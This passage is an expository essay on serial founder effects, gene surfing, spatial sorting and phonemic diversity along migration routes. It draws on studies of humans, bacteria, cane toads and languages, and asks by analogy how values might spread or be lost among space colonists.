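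This is better evidence than the worldwide line because it directly addresses the most obvious alternative. But Fortes-Lima and colleagues say that several expansions from the same homeland along similar routes, with later migrants partly replacing earlier ones, could leave much the same pattern. DNA from twelve people who lived in Zambia and South Africa between about 100 and 700 years ago gave mixed results. Those from South Africa resembled the Bantu speakers who live there today, but those from Zambia were genetically similar to present-day groups over a much wider area, perhaps because several migrations crossed there.

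### How mixing can produce the same line

In 2008, *Inferring Human Colonization History Using a Copying Model* warned that the good fit of serial founder models "might principally reflect recent admixture". Admixture is interbreeding between previously separate populations, and it smooths out differences in diversity.

Suppose, for example, that one group leaves a home population with an H of 0.77, passes through a single severe bottleneck, and settles at the far end of a continent with an H of 0.65. Thousands of years later, people from both ends move into the land between and have children together. Populations near home have mostly home ancestry, and those farther away have less. Two gene copies differ with probability 0.77 unless both come from the far-end group, in which case they differ with probability 0.65. A population with a fraction f of far-end ancestry therefore has

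H = 0.77 − 0.12f²

That gives 0.76 for a population with a quarter of its ancestry from the far end, 0.74 for one with half, and 0.70 for one with three quarters. Someone who sampled the continent from one end to the other would find a smooth decline, although there was only one founding. The decline here is curved, but slightly different mixing proportions would make it straight.

Pickrell and Reich (2014), in *Toward a new history and geography of human genes*, showed the same thing with full genetic simulations of 42 populations in a row. They simulated a chain with a bottleneck at every step, a history with only two severe bottlenecks followed by extensive mixing, and a history with no bottlenecks, in which people mixed with an archaic group such as Neanderthals and later with one another. Diversity declined smoothly in all three. The correlations between neighbouring variants along the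 genome, which geneticists also use to detect bottlenecks, looked similar too. These results contradict the claim, made in one of the two papers that popularised the serial founder model, that the decline "could only have arisen through successive bottlenecks".

The history without bottlenecks seems the least likely for humans. Ancestry from a long-separated group adds diversity, so this history could match the real decline only if such ancestry were most common in or near Africa. The archaic mixing that geneticists know best shows the opposite pattern. Harvard Gazette's *Claims of pure bloodlines?* (2025) reports that DNA from the Denisovans, an early human group known from a cave in Siberia, is most evident in east Asia and the Pacific islands. Such mixing would make the decline shallower. Mixing with an unknown archaic group inside Africa could still have added the required diversity there.

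The more obvious candidates for two severe bottlenecks are the departure from Africa and the isolation of the first Americans' ancestors in Beringia, the land that once joined Siberia to Alaska. *Novel alleles gained during the Beringian isolation period* uses both founder events to explain why some variants are common in one part of the world and absent from the rest. Its simulations were calibrated by fitting a serial founder model, so they cannot help to choose between the two-bottleneck history and a longer chain.

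According to Pickrell and Reich, the decline alone cannot show which history is correct, and preferring one depends on how much migration a person thought likely beforehand. Ancient DNA can replace some of that guesswork.

### Who lived there before

The serial founder model assumes that the people living in a region today descend mostly from its first settlers, which is untrue in many regions. Geneticists have DNA from two people who lived near Lake Baikal in Siberia about 24,000 and 17,000 years ago. Both were more closely related to present-day Native Americans than present-day Siberians are. Indigenous Siberians today descend largely from groups that arrived after the last ice age, so their DNA is a poor guide to the people who first crossed into America.

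In Europe, such changes may have altered the line. About 5,000 years ago, both farmers and hunter-gatherers lived in what is now Sweden. The farmers were genetically most like today's southern Europeans, while the hunter-gatherers were more like northern Europeans. Present-day Europeans have ancestry from both. The hunter-gatherers had less genetic diversity than Europeans or East Asians have now. If they were typical of early Europe, the region's diversity was lower before farmers arrived, and its close fit to the line today is partly the result of mixing.

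DNA inherited through mothers in one part of Germany shows at least two large population changes in the past 8,000 years. *Investigating population continuity with ancient DNA under a spatially explicit simulation framework* reports that similar studies have often rejected continuity in other parts of Europe because the genetic changes were too large for drift alone to explain. Nearly everybody in India has ancestry from two very different populations, which mixed mostly within the last 4,000 years. In Madagascar, about half of people's ancestry comes from groups related to those of southeast Asia. When Pickrell and Reich tested 103 populations worldwide, most showed signs of mixing between groups whose closest living relatives are now far apart. The test can miss old mixing in populations that have drifted a lot, so the true number may be higher.

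Haber, Mezzavilla and colleagues (2016), in *Ancient DNA and the rewriting of human history*, blame the habit of choosing the simplest model that fits present-day DNA. The serial founder model is a good example. Reich, who wrote the 2014 paper with Pickrell, told the Harvard Gazette in 2025 that mixing between quite different people is the rule rather than the exception.

Living people's DNA also contains traces of old mixing. A chain of foundings with no later contact produces a family tree whose branches split and never rejoin. Shriner, Tekola-Ayele and colleagues tested this in *Ancient Human Migration after Out-of-Africa* (2016), sorting the DNA of 3,528 people into 19 broad ancestries. They found four places where branches had rejoined. The clearest involved speakers of Cushitic languages in East Africa, who have both East African and Arabian ancestry. Earlier trees had placed them inconsistently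 because they belonged on two branches. The Kalash of Pakistan also have mixed ancestry. Ramachandran and colleagues had attributed the Kalash's unusual position on the FST graph to isolation, and both explanations could be right if the mixing came first.

The evidence for these events varies in strength. The main program that Shriner and colleagues used cannot formally test significance or determine which way the migrants went. Most of the 19 ancestries fit a tree consistently, and Shriner and colleagues still think that drift after serial foundings explains most of the differences among the ancestries. On this evidence, human history looks like a branching tree with some important cross-links, and the diversity of a population near a cross-link is a poor guide to how many people founded it.

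### False signals at the edge of a range

Diversity can also decline with distance in a species that has not expanded recently or mixed over long distances. Populations at the edge of a range receive migrants from fewer directions than those in the middle, so drift is stronger there and diversity is lower.

In *Boundary Effects Cause False Signals of Range Expansions in Population Genomic Data*, Kemppainen, Schembri and Momigliano (2024) simulated 81 populations, either in a row or in a nine-by-nine grid, to examine this effect. They let each species expand and then followed it for up to 128,000 generations, by which time the traces of the expansion had gone. Diversity still fell from the middle towards the edges. Peter and Slatkin's directionality index also showed a gradient, although it had not in Peter and Slatkin's own simulations. Larger samples do not solve the problem, because with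 enough genetic variants even a small difference between the middle and the edge becomes statistically significant.

A common way of using the index to locate an origin did even worse. It gave significant results about half the time when every simulated population exchanged migrants equally with every other, so there was no geographic pattern to find. Kemppainen and colleagues also found that the usual software reversed the index's sign, which led researchers to place origins where diversity was lowest.

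They then rechecked 28 data sets from Australian lizards, in 27 of which the common method had found a significant gradient. Once they had scaled the index by FST and allowed for the number of tests, none could be distinguished from what edges alone could produce. The new method did detect an expansion in the cane toad, which is known to have spread across northern Australia since people released it in Queensland in 1935. But the method is very cautious. It recognised only 7 percent of real expansions in the grid simulations, so some of the lizards may have expanded after all.

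Kemppainen and colleagues used no human data, and the edge effect they describe cannot explain the worldwide human decline by itself. The effect makes diversity highest in the middle of a range. The middle of the land route from Africa to South America is somewhere in Asia, but diversity is highest at the African end. The effect doesn't explain the Bantu result either, since diversity peaks near Cameroon, in the north-western corner of the region where people speak Bantu languages. That argument is a little weaker because related peoples live farther west, so Cameroon is not a true edge. The effect could more easily account for the results of studies of a single region, especially if the supposed origin lies near the centre.

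### Islands that nobody had settled before

The best human evidence for a chain of foundings comes from places where settlers found nobody to mix with, such as Polynesia. *Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander populations in genomic research* describes an analysis of 21 Pacific island populations in which settlement appears as a series of bottlenecks, starting in Samoa and ending on the easternmost islands, such as Rapa Nui (Easter Island). Gene variants disappear in a consistent direction along the branching routes, and the loss on each island depends on its position in the chain as well as its distance from the start.

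Archaeology provides a separate check on genetic dates. *Leveraging known Pacific colonisation times to test models* (2025) uses the remote Pacific to calibrate genetic dating because the region's settlement history is relatively simple, while that of southeast Asia and the islands around New Guinea is complicated and often ambiguous. It estimates from genetic data that one set of maternal lineages reached the Solomon Islands about 3,700 years ago, with a range of 3,000 to 4,500. That range overlaps with the radiocarbon dates for the start of the same migration.

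Papuan ancestry reached even the remote Pacific islands after the first settlers did, and then spread among the islands. The first settlers had not come from the nearest neighbouring populations. In the family tree that Pemberton and colleagues built, Maoris, Samoans and Micronesians group with two indigenous peoples of Taiwan rather than with the other peoples of Oceania, so New Guinea would be the wrong starting point for measuring distance along a chain of foundings.

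The smooth worldwide decline in genetic diversity with distance from Africa is strong evidence that people spread from there, and fairly good evidence that populations farther away went through more drift. It is weak evidence for a long series of small foundings, because two severe bottlenecks followed by mixing would produce much the same pattern. The case for serial foundings becomes convincing when independent evidence shows who settled a place and how many people came later. Researchers who found that values became more uniform with distance from Earth would need the same information, probably from passenger lists and migration records, before attributing the pattern to founder effects.

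## What spreads at the edge of an expanding population?

A population that spreads steadily into empty land may have no distinct founding parties, but the individuals at its edge have much the same role. Their descendants settle the next strip of land, so a variant they happen to carry can become common there even if it gives no advantage. Geneticists call this gene surfing. Selection at the edge also favours variants whose carriers move faster or have more offspring, and it can favour the same variants at every expanding edge.

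### Bacteria on a plate

In *Genetic drift at expanding frontiers promotes gene segregation*, Hallatschek, Hersen and colleagues (2008) observed surfing in the bacterium *E. coli*. They mixed two strains that differed only in the colour of a fluorescent protein and put a drop of about a million cells in the middle of a plate of nutrient jelly. The bacteria could not swim, so the colony expanded only as its cells divided. The researchers followed it under a microscope for four days.

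The two colours stayed finely mixed where the drop had landed. Outside that area they separated into single-colour sectors, like slices of a pie. Many narrow sectors began near the drop, but only a few wide ones reached the edge of the finished colony. Cells from the sectors grew no faster or slower than the original strain, so chance determined which sectors reached the edge.

Only the cells within about 70 micrometres of the colony's edge, roughly the width of a human hair, were still producing the next layer. This kept the colony in a permanent bottleneck however many cells it contained, so drift mattered even though it should be negligible among a million founders. Another colony began with 5 percent of its cells in one colour. Only two spots of that colour grew into sectors that reached the edge, but along those stretches its share rose from 5 percent to 100 percent.

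A sector disappears from the colony's edge when its two boundaries meet. Hallatschek and colleagues traced 92 boundaries and found that they wandered more than an ordinary random walk. They attribute this to bumps in the colony's edge, which push a boundary sideways because it tends to run at right angles to the nearby edge. Yeast colonies also formed sectors, but their boundaries were straighter and more sectors survived.

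The shape of the front determines whether one variant eventually takes all of it. *Life at the front of an expanding population* (Hallatschek and Nelson, 2008) models the boundaries between sectors, each held by one variant, as random walkers that disappear in pairs when they meet. On a straight front, the number of sectors halves each time the distance travelled quadruples, until one is left. In a round colony, the edge lengthens as the colony grows and eventually carries the boundaries apart faster than they wander together, so collisions stop and several sectors survive. Their number depends on the size of the starting patch, not on how many cells it held. In the simplest version of the model, quadrupling the patch's radius doubles the number of sectors.

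A round colony can therefore keep both colours indefinitely, even though nearly every cell on its edge has neighbours of its own colour. If values spread this way, a traveller could cross a whole region without meeting disagreement, then find the opposite view across a border. The exact numbers would not apply to settlement in all directions through space, because the front would be a surface rather than a line. But that front would also grow as it advanced, which should help separate regions survive.

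### Pulled and pushed fronts

In *Gene surfing in expanding populations*, Hallatschek and Nelson simulated a population spreading along a row of sites, each with room for a limited number of individuals, to find out where successful surfers start. Once the front was moving steadily, they labelled everyone by position, let offspring inherit the labels, and waited until one label had taken over. The winning label usually came from a little behind the tip, because many more individuals live there, even though an individual at the tip has the best chance of becoming the ancestor of the whole front.

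Diversity at the front fell by a constant proportion each generation. That proportion defined an effective population size for the front, much like the effective number of founders in a chain of colonies. The effective size was smaller than the number of individuals in the front and rose slowly with crowding. In one set of simulations, giving every site ten times as much room only doubled the effective size.

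Diversity at the front depended much more on whether a lone pioneer could reproduce. If it can, the few individuals at the tip lead the expansion, and biologists call the front pulled. If individuals need company to reproduce, perhaps for protection from predators or to avoid inbreeding, those at the tip have to wait for others to catch up. The denser population behind them then drives the advance, and the front is called pushed. Hallatschek and Nelson produced pushed fronts by stopping growth at any site where numbers were below a threshold. These fronts had a markedly larger effective size and kept their diversity longer, because later generations descended from individuals farther back, where the population was denser.

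In space settlement, the frontier is likely to become uniform faster if a single pioneer can do more alone. A small robotic craft that can build an industry by itself would produce a pulled front. A human colony that needs thousands of people and regular supplies before it can grow would be closer to a pushed front, so it should keep more of the home population's variety.

### Harmful variants at the front

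Surfing can also spread variants that harm their carriers. Selection usually removes these variants from a large, well-mixed population, but it is much less effective among the few individuals whose descendants form an advancing front. In the sector model, a harmful variant cannot hold a sector permanently, but it can surf for a time and become unusually common. If harmful variants arise often enough, the whole front deteriorates.

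Geneticists call this accumulated burden expansion load. In *Expansion Load and the Evolutionary Dynamics of a Species Range*, Peischl, Kirkpatrick and Excoffier (2015) simulated what happens when the load reduces a population's growth. In their simulations, nine in ten of the mutations that had any effect were harmful, and in the main example each changed its carrier's fitness by half a percent.

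The outcome depended on whether genes could recombine, giving offspring new combinations of them. Without recombination, the front slowed and sometimes stopped. Fitter individuals from the long-settled core then reached it and began a new advance, which lasted until the load built up again. With recombination, the front settled at a steady, slower pace. Migrants from the core rarely rescued it, because their good genes soon separated as they bred with local individuals. The load was also lighter when the population could spread in two dimensions, probably because more individuals took part in the advance.

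A "harmful" value would be one that slows a settlement's growth, as a taboo on a useful medicine might. Adopting a value system whole is closer to inheritance without recombination, while picking parts from several is closer to inheritance with it. Either way, a custom can be common on a frontier even though conditions there disfavor it, which historians would miss if they explained every frontier custom as an adaptation to those conditions.

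Some evidence of expansion load in people comes from Quebec. *Relaxed Selection During a Recent Human Expansion*, by Peischl, Dupanloup and colleagues, used genealogies to choose 102 French Canadians, half with ancestors who lived mostly on the front as settlers spread through the province and half with ancestors who stayed mostly in the core. Those with front ancestry were twice as likely to carry two copies of a rare, very harmful variant. This difference arose within six to nine generations, and inbreeding could not explain it. The effect on overall fitness was fairly small, but the difference may help explain why some recessive diseases are more common in recently settled parts of Quebec.

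### When one variant is faster

Even a clear advantage can take a long time to show. Weinstein, Lavrentovich and colleagues (2017), in *Genetic drift and selection in many-allele range expansions*, repeated the plate experiment with strains that spread at different speeds. The fastest advanced 1.18 millimetres a day and the slowest 1.07. They started 20 colonies with equal shares of the slowest strain and two fast ones, and another 20 with 80 percent of the slowest strain and 10 percent of each fast one.

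On average, the slowest strain declined in both sets, but individual colonies varied widely. In two of the colonies where the fast strains started at 10 percent, one of the fast strains died out. Someone who saw only those two colonies might have concluded that the missing strain was inferior.

Weinstein and colleagues also give a formula for how far a straight front must travel before selection outweighs chance. The distance is D/v², where D measures how much the boundaries wander and v is how far a boundary shifts towards the slower strain for each unit of advance. They measured D as 0.1 millimetres and v as 0.06, which gives a distance of about 28 millimetres, though the uncertainty in v alone means it could be anywhere from 16 to 63 millimetres. The colonies had advanced only 6.5 millimetres after the sectors formed, so chance still had a large influence on the outcome. A larger selective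 advantage increases v, and doubling v cuts the distance to a quarter.

A trait that helps at the frontier may not help elsewhere. A fourth strain grew fastest in shaken liquid, which has no edge, but the two fast strains spread faster on the plate.

### Spatial sorting

Faster movement can spread at the edge of an expanding population even if it gives individuals no extra offspring. The fastest individuals in each generation reach the edge first, and they breed with each other because the slower ones are still behind. Some of their offspring are even faster and form the next edge. Shine, Brown and Phillips (2011), in *An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time*, call this spatial sorting. They compare it to a rowing race in which boats that are close together occasionally swap crew members. Good rowers collect in the leading boats and then swap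 places mostly with other good rowers.

To rule out ordinary selection, Shine and his co-authors built a model in which an individual's tendency to move did not affect its number of offspring. Over 500 generations in a fixed territory, selection favoured neither movers nor stayers. After 100 generations of expansion, the genes for moving were common at the front.

Sorting can also change the population that stays behind. If all the large-winged insects leave an island, only small-winged ones remain to breed, and the island may end up with a flightless species. Similarly, a society that keeps sending its most restless members elsewhere could become more settled, even if nobody who stays changes their mind.

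The best-studied case in nature is the cane toad in Australia. According to *Constructing an Invasion Machine*, the toads spread by 1 to 15 kilometres a year in the first decades after their release and now spread by 55 to 60. In *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads*, Shine, Alford and colleagues (2021) combined 44 radio-tracking studies of 650 toads and found that, across tropical Australia, the distance a toad travelled per day rose from about 20 metres to about 200.

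That difference arose from a change at the front rather than from toads slowing down in long-settled areas, since toads in French Guiana, part of the species' native range, are also fairly sedentary. The change is at least partly genetic. Offspring raised in captivity under the same conditions still differ in how far they travel depending on where their parents came from, and *The accelerating anuran* reports that they also differ in how they hop.

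The toads did not speed up everywhere. The front moving south along Australia's east coast still advances less than 10 kilometres a year, probably because cold nights limit it. Toads in Hawai'i, where there was much less empty habitat to invade, have stayed sedentary. Sorting seems to need a long stretch of suitable, unoccupied land.

It is hard to tell how much of the acceleration came from sorting and how much from ordinary selection. Selection may have played a part, since pioneers have fewer competitors and so may have more offspring. But fast toads are more likely to die and to have spinal injuries, which suggests that they spread for some reason other than a benefit from speed. The 2011 paper concluded that there was too little data to settle the question, and the 2021 paper attributes the acceleration to both processes.

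Colonies at an expanding edge can also put more resources into spreading and fewer into upkeep. Léotard, Debout and colleagues (2009), in *Range Expansion Drives Dispersal Evolution In An Equatorial Three-Species Symbiosis*, studied two ant species that live on the same kind of tree in Cameroon and have spread slowly southwards with it. Among colonies of equal size, those nearer the southern edge produced more winged females, which can found new colonies, and fewer workers, which maintain the existing one. In one of the species, trees near the edge also changed occupants more often, perhaps because colonies with fewer workers die sooner.

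Traits that spread at the front may fade once it has passed. In the simulations of *After the games are over*, slow dispersers replaced fast ones if dispersing fast reduced reproduction in crowded conditions. Otherwise, fast dispersers could remain common for much longer. By the same reasoning, frontier values would be most likely to disappear from an old colony if they were a disadvantage in settled life.

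### The settlers of the Saguenay

Quebec's unusually complete records make it possible to test these ideas on people. In *Deep human genealogies reveal a selective advantage*, Moreau, Bhérer and colleagues (2011) analysed a genealogy of more than a million people from the settlement of Charlevoix and the Saguenay–Lac-Saint-Jean region between 1686 and 1960. They scored each ancestor by how recently settlers had founded the place where that ancestor had children. The first generation scored 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on.

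Most of the region's present population descends from people who lived on or near the front. The press release *Evolution during human colonizations* (2011) reports that women on the front married about a year earlier than women in the core, had 15 percent more children, and had 20 percent more children who went on to marry. A family line with a 20 percent advantage in every generation would have three times as many descendants after six generations as a line without it. Laurent Excoffier, one of the researchers, says couples on the front could marry younger because farmland was still available there, while most of the good land in the core was taken.

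The settlers' advantage may have come largely from where they lived. Any family that moved to the front could gain from the available land, whatever genes or values it had. If the children kept the family's values, those values would then spread along with its genes.

But family size also ran in families on the front, though not in the core. Moreau and colleagues infer that the trait can evolve during an expansion, but children need not have inherited it genetically. In *Social transmission of reproductive behavior increases frequency of inherited disorders*, Austerlitz and Heyer (1998) had already linked the region's high rates of some genetic diseases to a correlation between the family sizes of parents and children. As their title indicates, they thought people passed on the behaviour socially. If so, a custom that favoured large families helped spread whatever genes those families carried.

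Of the evidence here, this comes closest to showing how values spread, but it covers one region, one largely Catholic population, and a trait that affects the number of descendants unusually directly. It does not show that opinions about government or religion would spread the same way.

### Separate fronts

Separate fronts differ by chance, but less so when selection favors the same variant on all of them. Suppose many straight fronts start from the same even mix of variants A and B, and each advances until one variant has taken over. If neither has an advantage, A takes over about half the fronts, and two fronts chosen at random differ half the time. If A has enough of an advantage to take over nine fronts in ten, two fronts differ only 18 percent of the time. Every front ends up uniform in both cases, so an observer could not tell from one front whether selection had played a part.

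The Cameroon ants are an example of shared selection. One species protects its tree and the other is a parasite that gives it little or no protection, but both shifted from producing workers toward producing winged females as they spread. Sorting during the journey can have the same effect as screening a crew. If only strong fliers reach a group of islands, the birds on every island will descend from strong fliers.

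Fronts under the same selection can still differ. Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, ran repeated invasions of bean beetles through uniform laboratory landscapes and prevented spatial sorting in some of them. After ten generations, the invasions with sorting had spread 8.9 percent farther on average, but their spread was 41 times as variable. Each front probably began with a slightly different chance sample of genes, and sorting then magnified the differences. Selection for speed may therefore push every frontier society toward expansion and still leave some much more expansionist than others.

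### Hanson's race for the stars

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 1998, in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, that selection would eventually determine how interstellar colonists behave at the frontier. He assumed little about what the first colonists want. At each stop, colonists choose how long to stay, how many ships to launch, and how fast and far to send them. Those whose choices get their descendants to unclaimed places first also produce most of the people, or machines, who make the next choices. As long as colonists vary and pass on their behaviour, the frontier should end up with whatever behaviour spreads fastest, even if none of the founders valued expansion for its own sake.

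The "commons" in the title is a resource that everybody can use and nobody controls. People tend to overuse such a resource because somebody else can take whatever they save. Similarly, colonists who set aside part of a star system for their own enjoyment may launch later and lose the next system to rivals who put everything into ships.

Small differences in how soon settlers move on add up over long distances. Suppose stars are ten light years apart and the journey between them takes 20 years. One group stays ten years at each star before launching again, while another stays 13 because it spends some of its effort on other things. When the first group has travelled 10,000 light years, the second is about 900 light years behind, so the first group holds all the settlements near the frontier.

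Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, replied in a 2012 blog post, *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, that colonists who want the universe to contain happy lives can expand as fast as anyone else and create those lives later, using the territory they have settled. Until then, they need to spend only the time and resources it takes to preserve that goal. If this added one day to each stop in the example, the group would be less than one light year behind after 10,000 light years.

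This is a strong reply to the claim that only a love of expansion can survive, because people and some machines, unlike toads, could decide to move quickly now and settle down later. But it works only for values that can wait. Colonists who want comfort for themselves, or who refuse on principle to use up a star system's resources, would still fall behind. So selection would still favour patience and a willingness to use resources, but it would have much less effect on what the patient colonists eventually did with those resources.

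The reply also assumes the colonists keep their original purpose through thousands of stops. Some may come to treat expansion as the goal and would have no reason to end it when the others did. The patient colonists also have to hold the systems they have already settled.

Another solution is to end the race for territory. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, could stop competition from eliminating what people value. For space settlement, a binding agreement might be enough. If the parties divided up the destinations before anyone left, and could enforce the division, nobody would gain territory by hurrying.

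An agreement would be hard to enforce after departure, because nothing can overtake a ship already travelling at close to the speed of light. The parties would have to control launches or build the rules into the ships. If the agreement succeeded, selection would no longer override the founders' values, so those values would matter more, and whoever negotiated the terms would have particular influence.

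## Do languages lose sounds along migration routes?

Languages are a closer comparison for values than genes are, because people learn their language, like most of their values, from those around them. In *Phonemic Diversity Supports a Serial Founder Effect Model of Language Expansion* (2011), the psychologist Quentin Atkinson reported that languages tend to have fewer distinct sounds the farther they are from Africa, and he attributed this to a chain of small founding groups. Later studies confirmed the decline, but found that it is much weaker than the decline in genetic diversity and does not always fit best with an origin in Africa. His explanation has less support, because a founding group does not lose sounds the way it loses gene variants. Nearly every speaker uses all the sounds of the language.

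### Atkinson's study

Phonemes are the smallest units of sound that can change the meaning of a word. English "to" and "do" differ in one phoneme, and English has about 40. Atkinson scored 504 languages on their vowels, consonants and tones, which are differences in pitch that change a word's meaning. He then tested 2,560 places around the world as possible starting points, looking for those where the scores fell most regularly with distance.

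The best-fitting origins were in central and southern Africa. Distance from the best of them accounted for 30 percent of the variation in sound diversity among languages, or 19 percent after Atkinson allowed for how many people speak each language today. He cites figures of 80 to 85 percent for neutral genetic variants, which do not affect survival. His result is closer to other researchers' figures of 18 percent for mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers, and 14 to 28 percent for physical traits.

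Atkinson bases his explanation on the observation that languages with fewer speakers tend to have fewer phonemes. Every language gains and loses phonemes over time, but if small groups are more likely to lose them, each founding party ends up with a slightly smaller set, and the next party starts from that set. Atkinson treats language as an example of culture in general, so he thinks the decline supports the idea of "a cultural founder effect", which may have limited the complexity of societies at the front of the human expansion.

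The decline also remained when he averaged the languages into 50 families, when he left out regions settled only after the last ice age peaked, and when he allowed for population density and the number of languages spoken nearby. Within the Americas, scores fell with distance from the Bering Strait, as expected if people entered there, but distance accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation.

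### Tones, vowels and consonants

Atkinson took his data from the World Atlas of Language Structures, which sorts languages into broad classes instead of counting their phonemes. A language has no tones, a simple tone system or a complex one. It has 2 to 4 vowels, 5 or 6, or 7 to 14. Its consonant inventory falls into one of five size classes. Atkinson put the three scores on a common scale and averaged them, so tones, vowels and consonants each make up a third of the final score.

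The linguist Mark Liberman objected in Language Log's *Phonemic diversity decays "out of Africa"?* (2011) that this measure of phonemic diversity gives tone far too much weight. A language that goes from no tones to a simple tone system gains 0.44 points, while one that acquires about seven more consonants, enough to move up a class, gains only 0.28. Because nearly all sub-Saharan African languages have tones, tone alone puts Africa 0.52 points above Europe and 0.46 above South America, roughly the whole average difference between the regions. Tone can also spread between neighbouring languages, so its prevalence in Africa may be much more recent than the migration out of the continent.

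Atkinson found a decline in each of the three scores separately, so tone is not the whole explanation. Distance accounts for about 15 percent of the variation in tones, 16 percent in vowels and 7 percent in consonants. The low figure for consonants matters because most languages have many more consonants than vowels or tones.

Actual phoneme counts show a weaker decline than Atkinson's broad classes did, although he had expected the classes to hide some of it. In *Can a linguistic serial founder effect originating in Africa explain the worldwide phonemic cline?*, Fort and Pérez-Losada (2016) counted the phonemes in 366 of his languages using UPSID, a database that lists each language's phonemes. The number of phonemes fell by 3.4 to 6.5 for every 10,000 kilometres from Atkinson's African origin, and other databases gave similar slopes. But distance accounted for only about 10 percent of the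 variation, so it is a poor guide to how many sounds a particular language has.

### Where the decline begins

The decline in genetic diversity best fits an origin in Africa, but the results for phonemes depend on the data and the method. Cysouw, Dediu and Moran (2012), in *Comment on "Phonemic Diversity Supports a Serial Founder Effect Model"*, repeated Atkinson's search with phoneme counts from UPSID and found two origins, one in East Africa and one in the Caucasus. When they allowed a curved relationship between phoneme count and distance, the best-fitting origin was New Guinea, where languages have few phonemes, and the counts rose away from it. They also applied the method to other language features and found "origins" all over the world.

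C.-C. Wang and three co-authors (a different team from the one that studied Native American genes) criticised the weighting of the scores and used their own phoneme data. They also found a decline with distance from Africa, but the decline was stronger with distance from Europe and central Asia.

In *Response to Comments on "Phonemic Diversity Supports a Serial Founder Effect Model"* (2012), Atkinson replied that the UPSID counts also support an African origin after allowing for numbers of speakers and relationships between languages, although the likely area then includes the Caucasus. He traced Wang's result to four closely related outliers from southeast Asia. Without them, distance from Africa accounts for 22 percent of the variation, and distance from either Europe or central Asia accounts for 21 percent, a difference too small to identify the origin. When Atkinson put the four languages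 back and used a fuller statistical model, an African origin fit the data only slightly better than a European one, and he accepts that the difference is not decisive.

Atkinson also saw no reason to expect a founder effect in other features of language, since a language that becomes simpler in one way may become more complex in another. This is a fair defence of the result for phonemes, but it undermines the wider claim about culture. If word order and grammar need not follow the pattern, there is little reason to expect that marriage customs or ideas of justice will.

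In a larger 2015 study, Nicole Creanza and colleagues found that the best-fitting origin was in northern Europe. In *A serial founder effect model of phonemic diversity based on phonemic loss*, Pérez-Losada and Fort (2018) point out that this region is about equally far from South America and Oceania, the two regions whose languages have the fewest phonemes. They keep Atkinson's origin because archaeology and genetics show that people spread from Africa. That choice is sensible, but it means the phonemes are not independent evidence for an African origin.

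### Fifty families, not 504 languages

Related languages usually have similar sounds and are spoken near each other, so 504 languages provide far fewer than 504 independent observations. Atkinson's statistical model allowed for this. Jaeger, Pontillo and Graff (2012), in *Comment on "Phonemic Diversity Supports a Serial Founder Effect Model"*, tested whether it did so adequately by shuffling the data and rerunning his analysis.

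First, they moved each language to the location of another language in the same family. This removed any connection between a language's sounds and its own distance from Africa. Yet all 10,000 shuffled data sets showed a significant decline, and nearly a tenth showed one at least as strong as the real one. The evidence therefore comes from the locations of whole families, and the sample includes only about 50 families.

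Jaeger and his colleagues then scattered the families at random around the globe. A reliable test should find a significant decline in about 5 percent of these shuffled data sets, but Atkinson's method found one in 20.7 percent, because it tries thousands of origins and keeps the one that fits best. It also picked Africa as the most likely origin more often than anywhere else. But only 0.11 percent of the shuffled data sets had a decline as strong as the real one. The pattern among families is therefore probably not a coincidence, although Jaeger and his colleagues call this a best case for Atkinson and think more realistic simulations might weaken it.

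A pattern among a few dozen families could come from large regional differences instead of a steady loss along a route. Two other critics, Van Tuyl and Pereltsvaig, noted that the decline does not appear within every continent. Atkinson answered that a single continent has too few independent languages for a reliable test, and that recent migrations have more effect at that scale. Both points are reasonable, but the theory still lacks the kind of regional check that geneticists carried out in the Americas and among Bantu speakers.

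### Comparing sounds with genes directly

If each colony is founded from the one before it, members of an early colony should differ by the same amount from members of every later one. Hunley, Bowern and Healy (2012), in *Rejection of a serial founder effects model of genetic and linguistic coevolution*, looked for this pattern in genes and phonemes. They used 614 microsatellites from 100 populations and 908 distinct phonemes from 725 languages.

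Language Log's *Phonemic SFE disconfirmed* (2012) describes genetic differences that formed flat tiers. The San of southern Africa differed by about the same amount from each of the other 99 populations, whether they lived nearby or thousands of kilometres away. The next tier consisted of the differences between the other 19 African populations and the 80 outside Africa, and later splits produced further tiers.

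The phonemes had no tiers, though languages far apart differed somewhat more than neighbours, which could result from neighbours borrowing each other's sounds. When Hunley and colleagues tried to build a family tree from the phonemes, each method gave a different tree, and none resembled the genetic one. They concluded that phonemes reflect recent contact but change too fast to preserve traces of ancient foundings.

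Creanza, Ruhlen and colleagues (2015), in *A comparison of worldwide phonemic and genetic variation in human populations*, reached a similar conclusion with more data. They compared 728 phonemes from 2,082 languages with genetic data from 246 populations and found that both sounds and genes were more alike in places closer together, according to Stanford News' *Human dispersal and the evolution of languages show strong link*. But the sounds reflected more recent separations than the genes did and did not necessarily follow lines of descent, according to The Molecular Ecologist's *Phonemes and Genomes* (2015).

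Atkinson had argued that phoneme sets are more stable than this. Language family accounts for about half the worldwide variation in his scores, so related languages must keep roughly the same number of sounds for a long time. He also thinks borrowing can help preserve a decline in phoneme numbers along a migration route, because languages mostly borrow from neighbours with a similar number of phonemes. The variation between families is good evidence of stability over the lifetime of a language family, but humans left Africa 50,000 to 70,000 years ago, well before the origin of any family that linguists have securely established.

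The Bantu expansion is a problem for the second point. Genetic diversity falls along the route that Bantu speakers took from western Africa, but the linguist Paul Heggarty notes in slides for a talk that their languages picked up phonemes from other languages as they spread. He adds that nearly all the languages there replaced earlier ones within the last 4,000 years. A large set of phonemes in an African language today may therefore have nothing to do with the language of the people who first left the continent.

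Languages can also spread without their speakers migrating. *Language: Its Origin and Ongoing Evolution* (2023), a review, cites mismatches of about 20 percent between language families and the genetic history of their speakers. A community that adopts its neighbours' language acquires a new set of phonemes but keeps its genes, so knowing who founded the community would not explain how many phonemes it now uses.

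### Every speaker has the whole set

The analogy with genes would still be flawed even with better data. A small group of settlers often lacks a rare gene variant because most people do not carry it. But nearly everyone who speaks a language uses all of its phonemes. If two English speakers started a colony, their children would hear the same 40 or so phonemes as children back home.

The formula for a founding also predicts no loss of phonemes, because a community whose speakers all have the same phonemes has no diversity to lose. Chance can affect which languages a founding party takes from a region where people speak several, but it cannot remove a phoneme from a language that everyone in the party speaks fully.

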